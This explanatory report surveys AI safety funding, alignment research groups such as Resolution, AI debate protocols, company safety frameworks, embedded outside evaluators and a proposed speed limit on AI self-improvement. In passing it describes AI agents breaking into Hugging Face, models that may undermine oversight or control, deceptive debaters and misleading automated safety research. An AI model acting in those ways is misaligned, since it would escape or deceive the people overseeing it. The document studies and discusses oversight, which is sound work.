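| Anthropic's employees, with the company's match | $60 billion | $70 billion |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | did not yet exist | $74 billion |
| Total | $370 billion | $482 billion |
| 10% a year | $37 billion | $48 billion |

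The founders' pledge grew much less than the company did, because they own about 10% of it, not 13%. The November total would be $429 billion using the tax filing's $167 billion for the OpenAI Foundation. A speaker in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* also arrived at perhaps $400 billion, so the size of the assets is not seriously in doubt. It is much less certain that donors will spend 10% a year, or that they will spend much of it on AI safety.

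### How much could reach AI safety

PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, tried to answer that question in July with a model that begins with similar assets and then discounts them. In outline:

annual funding = assets × share that owners can sell × yearly payout × share that goes to AI safety.

The main result uses $221.5 billion from the OpenAI Foundation and $78.3 billion from Anthropic's founders, and leaves out the employees. Funding for AI safety, strictly defined, is $0.41 billion in 2027. It rises to $6.84 billion in 2028, when the foundation and the founders can both sell their shares under the model's assumptions, and then stays about level until 2035. That is less than a fifth of Ransohoff's $37 billion.

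In the model, the Foundation's pool is almost three times as large as the founders', but the founders give more to AI safety, $3.68 billion a year compared with $3.17 billion. That is 4.7% of the founders' wealth and only 1.4% of the Foundation's.

The date when owners can sell matters most at first, accounting for a nearly seventeenfold rise in a single year. After that, payout and choice of cause matter most. The model multiplies its assumptions, so halving either one halves the result, and there is little evidence about what either will be. PierreChuzeville highlights the founders' share of Anthropic, where each percentage point is worth about $326 million a year, but the listing documents have largely settled that number. The model's figures imply a share of about 11%. Correcting this to 10% lowers the total by less than half a billion dollars, which the rise in Anthropic's value more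 than offsets.

The OpenAI Foundation's record so far is much further from the model's forecast. If the Foundation kept spending $130 million a year on AI resilience, and all of it counted as AI safety, it would provide about 4% of the $3.17 billion in the forecast. One year of grants before OpenAI has listed is a poor basis for predicting future giving, but it is the only evidence of how this donor behaves, and it makes the $6.84 billion look optimistic.

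PierreChuzeville also doubts that the field could spend so much well. PierreChuzeville's model caps useful spending at $0.92 billion in 2028, and the cap does not reach the full $6.84 billion until 2033, when about $20 billion would be unspent. This limit seems too low, since Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI in 2026. Part of the difference comes from different definitions, as the model's total for AI safety funding in 2025 is $0.22 billion, about half of what Manifund counts for Coefficient Giving alone.

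### If AI shares fall

TNW argues that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for scrutinizing AI just as the need for scrutiny grew. It is hard to dispute that a fall would cut the budget. Anthropic's charitable commitments, excluding the founders' pledge, lost about $12 billion in value between the first day of trading and 23 November, about twelve times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI this year. The Public Benefit Fund's extra shares would magnify the swings, because the fund receives them only when the company's value has risen.

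If the shares fell because models had stopped improving, some of the danger would probably recede too. If they fell after a serious accident, safety groups would have less money at a time when more scrutiny was needed.

Grants also need not fall as much as donors' wealth. If the assets in PierreChuzeville's model lost 80% of their value, about $1.4 billion would still be available in 2028, more than the model's estimate of what the field could use. Donors can further protect their budgets by selling some shares as soon as the rules permit and investing the money elsewhere. This works only if they sell before a crash, and most of Anthropic's staff cannot sell the bulk of their shares until spring.

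Ransohoff cites FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in 2022, as a warning. Its founders had paid for a large charitable fund, and many grantees never received money they had been counting on. A research group that hires staff this winter based on Anthropic's share price would be taking a similar risk. Older donors may not be able to make up a shortfall, if Chen is right that Moskovitz and Tallinn also have much of their wealth in AI.

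### Whether critics can take the money

TNW also raises concerns about groups that judge AI companies while being funded by those companies' wealth. Its example is the investigation into the break-in at Hugging Face, for which Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two researchers from METR, another group that evaluates AI models. Redwood had a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

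The example is weaker than it looks, because Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Facebook. Berger told Semafor, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Redwood would have been in a much more awkward position if its grant had come from the OpenAI Foundation. A damning report could plausibly lower OpenAI's value by 1%, which would cost the Foundation about $1.7 billion, more than it has promised to give away this year. A group hoping to have its grant renewed could work this out and might hold back criticism without any threat from the Foundation.

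Some funders, such as Astralis, avoid the problem by refusing the money. Astralis also refuses money from governments or political parties active in AI policy, and had still mobilized more than $60 million in 2026 by August. But its $100 million target for the year is less than half of what Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation alone, so groups that follow the same rule will have much less money available.

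Refusing all money from these funders may also be stricter than necessary. A mathematician working on alignment theory can take OpenAI's money without having to judge OpenAI, but someone inspecting its models cannot. A former Anthropic employee who has sold their shares no longer gains when Anthropic does well, though friendships and loyalties may last longer. The Public Benefit Fund is a harder case because Anthropic owns it outright. The company has promised more detail on the fund's governance in the coming months. Unless outsiders choose the recipients, any group that tests Claude, Anthropic's AI model, should treat a grant from the fund as a payment from Anthropic.

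## Resolution and other independent research groups

Resolution, an alignment nonprofit that launched in mid-2026, has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest ever for AI safety. Geoffrey Irving, its co-founder and chief scientist, was previously chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Before that he worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other founders came from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that has since merged with Resolution.

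### Why its founders wanted a new organization

AI companies mostly align their models by experiment. They train a model, look for bad behaviour and change the training until the behaviour stops. Resolution accepts that these methods work on current models, but doubts that they will give good grounds for confidence before a company trains a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

Irving gave the example of Sparrow, a DeepMind model he worked on around 2022, on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization. Sparrow had learned to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When the team also trained it on poetry, its factual answers stayed free of racism, but it would readily write racist poems. One old model is weak evidence about much better ones, and Irving agrees that models may generalize better as they improve. He argues more persuasively that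 a company will notice if training fails to make a model capable and try again, but may not get a second attempt if training fails to make a superintelligence safe.

Mathematics could help because researchers can use it to describe systems that do not exist yet. Resolution hopes to prove, under simplifying assumptions, that some training methods stay safe as systems improve and that others fail. It does not expect to prove anything as strong about real neural networks. Its research areas include learning theory (how networks come to behave as they do), scalable oversight (how people can supervise work they cannot check themselves) and "personas" (clusters of traits that models pick up from human writing). Irving does not know which areas will produce something useful, and hopes one or two will be enough.

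The founders want all this in one large organization partly for speed. Separate groups that exchange ideas every six months would do so only six times in three years, and Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive in two or three. A large organization can also spread the cost of computer security, which AI companies may insist on before they share their best models.

Resolution also plans to have AI do much of the research. AI models do best on tasks with answers that someone can check, such as proofs. Irving therefore thinks AI could speed up theory more than it speeds up experiments, leaving people to choose the definitions and the questions.

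### What the $160 million pays for

According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is unconditional. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The unconditional part alone falls within the $100 million to $150 million that the founders had at first wanted to raise. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after its first conversation with the founders.

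Resolution had almost 30 staff by about August, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, and aims for 40 to 80 full-time equivalents by mid-2028. The announcement sets no period for the grant. If the unconditional part lasted three years, with an average of 50 staff, it would come to

$108 million ÷ 3 ÷ 50 = $720,000 per person per year.

Salaries account for only part of this, although Resolution pays much more than nonprofits and universities usually do. It also plans to spend heavily on using AI models and on chips for small and medium-sized experiments, but not on large training runs. It will grant a small part of the money to other groups. Even on a strict count, nearly all of the programme concerns extreme risk.

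### How AI debate works

In AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large piece of software. One system writes the code, and the other looks for faults and claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the second disputes one step, which relies on a software library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is in use, and a person can check that without reading the rest of the code.

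In experiments at OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Some dishonest debaters won with arguments so complicated that neither side could find the flaw. The honest debater could only say that there was probably a mistake somewhere, and the judge had little reason to agree. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Irving thinks it could affect any method in which AI systems help people supervise AI.

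Brown-Cohen and colleagues reduce the problem by changing who has to find the flaw. One system, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and the other, Bob, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice must then pick an estimate she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If her argument is so muddled that neither system can tell where it fails, she cannot show that Bob's low estimates are wrong, and she loses.

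Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, propose a simpler set of rules. Suppose that people would accept a claim if most of the 99 papers on the subject were correct and supported it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random, and the chance that he picks a bad one is at least

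17 ÷ 66 = 26%.

Bob can do this without knowing where the flaw is. If he checked ten different papers, he would find a bad one at least 96% of the time.

A whole paper may be too hard for a person to judge, so Alice has to keep breaking the claim down until she reaches something a person can judge. With three levels, and at least a one in four chance of picking a false part at each, a single debate would end at a false claim at least one time in 64. Three hundred debates would find a false claim about 99% of the time. If each claim had 99 parts, checking everything would mean judging 99 × 99 × 99 = 970,299 claims.

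Now suppose Alice says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support her. A single bad paper would overturn the majority, so Bob might have to check all 50. Li and colleagues let Bob win by showing that the argument is this fragile. But Alice then also loses when her claim is true, unless she can find a sturdier argument for it. Li and colleagues prove that no other rules can do much better while treating human judgement as a black box that answers questions. Further progress will therefore need some assumption about how people judge.

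These results depend on people judging the smallest claims correctly. They also apply to debaters much better than current models, which Irving says can manage only a couple of exchanges before their accuracy drops sharply.

### Whether AI can do alignment research

Irving and another Resolution founder, Jacob Pfau, co-wrote a strong case against trusting automated alignment research, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that AI systems doing this research could produce a convincing but wrong assessment that the next model is safe, even if they were not trying to deceive anyone. Training on human feedback rewards work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that people miss.

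AI systems that share their training may also share their mistakes, which makes their combined evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. All three will miss it 0.1% of the time if they fail independently, but 10% of the time if they all have the same flaw.

Proofs solve part of this problem. A correct proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but someone must still judge whether the assumptions fit a real AI system. Proofs can also contain mistakes. An earlier version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors found and fixed. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argues that alignment research is less short of technical labour than of judgement about which questions matter and how to make them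 precise. In March, Africa thought AI was unlikely to supply that judgement within 18 months.

The most encouraging results come from tasks where success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents looked for training methods to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. The 28 people in the comparison may have had less time and incentive than researchers at a leading company, and the results may not carry over to open-ended research. Resolution is trying to automate open-ended research, and its founders say they are not confident that automation will work in time.

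### Other research groups

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is making a similar bet. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded it with the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI to do so. RESI compares AI safety with early cryptography, when people patched codes after someone broke them. Cryptographers later defined security precisely and designed codes to meet the definition, and some of those codes have withstood decades of attack. The comparison may be too hopeful, because cryptographers choose the mathematics of a code, while nobody designs the inner workings of a trained neural network in the same way.

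The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also does theoretical research, but on a narrower question. It is looking for formal explanations of how a neural network produces its behaviour, which researchers could use to detect misalignment. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director calls this "an ambitious bet" and expects the group to grow rapidly. Published figures for its staff and budget are inconsistent.

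The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley, studies machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because they may have information it lacks. FAR.AI relies more on experiments, and its researchers are known for finding ways to beat Go programs that play better than any human. Its main grant, from Coefficient Giving, is worth about $9.6 million a year. The Center for AI Safety also does technical research, but is better known for its 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

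The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has largely moved from research to policy and public communication. According to MIRI (2025), it focused on technical research from 2000 until about 2022 and has since worked to raise the alarm about the race to superintelligence. *The Problem* (MIRI, 2024) reports that MIRI's research scientists expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade.

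MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and $8 million in 2026. Its first fundraiser in six years aimed for $6 million but raised just over $1.8 million, though it secured all the available matching funds. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, together enough to cover more than a year and a half of spending at the 2026 rate.

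MIRI worked on the technical problem for two decades and then changed course, which gives some reason to doubt Resolution's approach. Resolution's unconditional funding is about 15 times what MIRI expected to spend in 2025. Irving responds that very few people have ever worked on alignment theory, and that AI can now do serious mathematics. Those are good reasons to try again, but by Resolution's own account, no nonprofit theory group has yet affected how companies build their most advanced models.

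TNW reports a $36,566,000 grant from Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research, made in November 2025 and listed in public grant records. Manifund reports more than $70 million from Coefficient Giving to Redwood in a list of 2026 funding that was missing from those records. The two are therefore probably separate grants, worth more than $106 million together. If Manifund's figure is instead a running total that includes the first grant, the new money comes to about $35 million.

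### How people enter the field

Most new researchers enter through fellowships, which usually offer a few months of research under an experienced mentor. These programmes expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Some receive thousands of applications for each round, so reviewers can spend little time on each one and probably turn away many good candidates. Yet many programmes take fewer people than they have room for. MATS, an unusually prestigious fellowship, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. The share may well be lower for other programmes.

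Employers are mainly short of experienced people. Newcomers need supervision and few people can provide it, so research groups hire only the juniors who can already work independently. Good research managers are especially hard to find, although they need not be outstanding researchers. Senior operations staff are scarce too, because most candidates have run organizations or learned about AI safety, but not both. A vacancy for a generalist can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Few fellowships train people for these jobs or for computer security, a requirement in nearly half of AI companies' postings on one specialist job board.

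Resolution could make the mismatch worse. Even a staff of 80 would equal at most 4% of one year's fellowship graduates, and Resolution does not plan to hire people who need much mentoring. Its founders admit that this could harm younger researchers' prospects, and ask for ideas about creating positions for them elsewhere. Africa also expects senior researchers to become more valuable as AI takes over technical work. But people acquire judgement through years of research, so a field that stops hiring beginners will later run short of experts. That shortage will matter a great deal unless Irving is right that superintelligence is two or three years away.

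### Whether independence is worth the handicap

Outside groups that lack the best models and the computing power to train their own face a serious problem with some experiments. It is hard to study how large-scale training changes a model without access to that training, and companies may be unwilling or unable to share their newest models.

Other work does not need that access. Proving the debate results, for example, did not require a frontier model. Owain Evans and colleagues, working outside the large AI companies, discovered "emergent misalignment" when a model they had trained to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws also began to praise dictators. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI later did related work. Irving says that the companies do hardly any theory, which leaves a gap for outsiders. However, Jonah Brown-Cohen, who worked on both debate papers, is at Google DeepMind.

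It may be harder to get companies to use the results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Scalable oversight in a looser sense seems more common. Irving says that all the leading companies use AI to help supervise AI, and Li and colleagues describe large-scale mathematical training in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. Companies have more reason to adopt methods that also make their models better at mathematics than to adopt a safer method that is two to ten times slower. Irving thinks that adopting the slower method might require a pause in the AI race.

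Resolution's founders could have joined an AI company and gained the use of its models and security. They stayed outside partly because they may find that alignment is very difficult, and want to be free to say so loudly. They also think company safety teams have settled on too few approaches, most of them experimental. OpenAI has acknowledged the value of outside work, and its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* commits $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund that Irving's former team ran at the UK institute.

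Resolution is not fully independent. It has only one funder, Coefficient Giving, and its researchers plan to use Codex and Claude Code, the programming tools of OpenAI and Anthropic. Although the companies could not stop Resolution from publishing a discouraging result, either could refuse it early access to a new model. Such a refusal would do more harm as Resolution automates more of its research.

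Working outside a company still seems worth the handicap for theory, which needs less access and may produce results that a company would rather not publicize. For research on how large models change during training, working inside a company is probably more useful. Even so, Irving told 80,000 Hours that many company safety researchers should leave for governments or nonprofits, because the companies already have so many that one more adds little.

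## Safety work inside AI companies and the outside inspectors

Irving's advice to leave the AI companies has a drawback, because a company's own staff are best placed to hold back a model before outsiders know it exists. The leading developers set out in their safety frameworks when they would hold back a model. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to let outside inspectors work in their offices.

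### How a safety framework works

A framework starts with a capability threshold, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Company staff test each new model against the threshold. If the model reaches the threshold, or staff cannot rule that out, the company is supposed to add safeguards, such as filters for dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model. Someone then decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

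The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It requires safeguards before the release of any model rated "High", meaning the model could make existing routes to severe harm easier. If a model could open entirely new routes, it is rated "Critical" and needs safeguards even during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, but management makes the decision and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI also has outside groups run tests to supplement its own.

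Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Under the September 2025 version of its framework, a model that reaches one needs a safety case before release, meaning a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The same version extended this review to some large-scale internal uses.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to work in much the same way, with set safeguards for each threshold, but *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) relies more on disclosure. It separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans, which are to publish a roadmap of safety work and regular risk reports, with rules for outside review. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, welcomed the extra transparency but noted that it still depends largely on self-reporting. GovAI also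 worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

These policies are voluntary, and companies can revise them quickly. Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Many of the changes may be minor, but an outsider must compare each version with the last to find out. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, so OpenAI could relax its own safeguards when the rival's release has already increased the risk.

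### A threshold in practice

If AI models do most of a company's research, they may help produce stronger successors faster than its safety staff can check them. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from such automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit, reviewed Anthropic's argument about risks from automated R&D and saw evidence that the public could not. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of an internal review, and five passages missing from the public version.

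In June METR (2026) reported on a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, which it had tested before release on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed, and the tasks proved too easy to reveal its limits. METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on the model's poor choice of success measures in an open-ended research task, on results that fitted the trend from earlier models, and on a little supporting evidence that Anthropic had chosen to share.

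By August, Anthropic was assessing whether AI had doubled the speed of its research. Its public risk report said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version expressed less confidence that the factor was below two. It gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

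METR then carried out its own study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks. "Earlier" here means from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, the rate with AI's contribution alone would be

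1 + 80% × (2 − 1) = 1.8 times the earlier rate.

Anthropic is at the threshold if all the acceleration counts, and below it if only the part due to AI counts. The uncertainty is much larger than the difference between these two results. When the result is this close, a company with a commercial interest in it should not be the only judge.

### Safety staff and computing power

OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources for in-house safety work. In July 2023 it said it would devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had already secured to aligning superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike led the new team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that it never received the promised 20%.

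Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share would have shrunk as the company grew, because the 20% applied only to computing power secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's total later rose tenfold, the promised amount would be

20% ÷ 10 = 2% of the new total.

A promise to give a safety team some percentage means little unless the company says what it is a percentage of and publishes what the team actually receives.

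Anthropic has already transferred dozens of technical staff from the teams that make its models more capable to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are now moving, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That is more people than Resolution plans to employ by mid-2028. But Anthropic describes its recent measures as experiments, so the transfers may not last.

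Companies also jointly fund some outside research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. That October, they and several philanthropists announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million.

### Inspectors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a safety group that looks for signs that models deceive their developers or undermine their control, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. It says tests of a finished model could not have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm while a company is using it internally, and outsiders can't judge that danger without knowing whether the company's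 monitoring covers every use.

Early in 2026, METR tried a closer form of inspection, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the text in which they work through a problem). METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

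In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) to commit the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started work. The team's six members have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it for money. It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

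OpenAI announced four smaller pilots on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). The table compares the METR team at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI pilots.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
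| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team | Limited to agreed areas | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Publication | No company veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | Public reports, including an account of the limits on its work | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions |

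Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will see at least one model OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. This is a serious restriction because much of the case for embedded inspectors concerns models the public has not seen. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access. Transluce accepts no payment and will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's answers.

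Assessors' findings may also take time to be published. The principles that OpenAI published in September give the company a chance to fix problems before an assessor reports them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but harder to defend if an assessor finds that a model already in use is dangerous in a way OpenAI cannot quickly fix.

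Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. OpenAI presents the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that may be true, but notes that Altman's own promise was much stronger. He also credits OpenAI with choosing credible assessors without being forced to. By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo may therefore be unable to tell whether the models can act against users, or whether the safeguards would catch them doing so.

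METR's better access to Anthropic gave the public little evidence. For its November study, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

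On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic refused to give the committee the full report, but accepted in its reply that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Anthropic's concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how it speeds up research could intensify the race that worries METR. A regulator bound to secrecy could check the evidence, but without one the public has to trust METR.

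METR could say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and describe in general terms what was missing. Anthropic could not make a damning conclusion reassuring by deleting paragraphs. This makes the arrangement more useful than an audit that a company can suppress, although METR cannot order anyone to stop.

### Amodei's speed limit on self-improvement

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes a legal "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. The law would limit how quickly AI companies can use new models to build better ones. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme case, in which each generation of models builds the next without people taking part in the process or understanding it.

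After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. If a company finished training such a model on 1 March and the wait was 90 days, its researchers could not use it to help design a successor until 30 May, though they could keep using the previous model.

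To enforce this, the agency would need a test for "significantly more capable". It would also have to separate research that makes models more capable from research that makes them safer, which is difficult because a training method that makes a model more reliable may do both. Someone, such as an embedded evaluator, would need to see how the company uses its models internally.

Amodei's other proposals would require frontier companies to have such evaluators and to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block their training, internal use or release. A block would follow if a model reached a capability threshold and safety and security had not kept up.

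Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period of 14 days, during which its staff may still use the new model for safety and security work. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January or later. Separately, it paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that catch misuse.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate what these steps would achieve. If a 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain. A 14-day wait, kept up as AI accelerates, would delay the same milestones by about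 two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

Simple multiplication would suggest a bigger effect. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that AI needs six more generations after self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each comes to

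6 × 14 = 84 days.

But the delay would be that long only if research stopped completely during each wait. Häggström finds the offer inadequate even on generous assumptions.

The proposed law also looks too weak to achieve Amodei's own aims. He wrote in September that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment research. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would provide less than half a year of extra time. The agency would have to lengthen the wait considerably, or most of the delay would have to come from the capability thresholds.

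Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, resuming slowly only if the talks failed. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. They disagree most about how hard alignment is. Nobody has good evidence that a year or two would be enough, which is a reason to prefer a law that lets the agency extend the wait.

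### Whether companies can police themselves

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei agrees with many of his critics that AI companies should not regulate themselves. For now, the companies write their own frameworks, decide whether their models meet them, and change the rules when they wish. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to giving so much power to Amodei, whose company is winning the race he wants to slow. A limit that applied equally to everyone could preserve Anthropic's lead.

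The companies have some good reasons to revise their safety frameworks. Nobody writing a policy in 2023 could have anticipated the models of 2026, so fixed rules would soon be bad ones. GovAI also thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a commitment it will not follow. These reasons justify revisions, but outsiders cannot rely on a framework when it matters most if the company can change it.

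Amodei's broader defence is what he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. The sequence of promises in September is consistent with this. But OpenAI's pilots show that a rival can copy the announcement and offer much less. Mowshowitz adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence sooner by staying in front to set an example.

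Embedded inspectors are the most substantial reply, because they can contradict a company's account of itself. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to do this, and that its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's criticism of the August risk report shows that it can be more independent than Gyges suggests, but he is right that its authority depends on Anthropic's consent.

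Public grades put some outside pressure on the companies too. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade the companies using public evidence and their survey answers. In the July 2025 edition, which used 33 indicators in six areas, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. xAI and Meta received Ds, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek received Fs. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. These grades predate the 2026 frameworks and inspections.

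The survey shares the frameworks' weakness of relying partly on what companies report about themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that METR, Apollo and other outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release. A grader can learn from this answer that testing took place, but not whether a bad result would have stopped the release.

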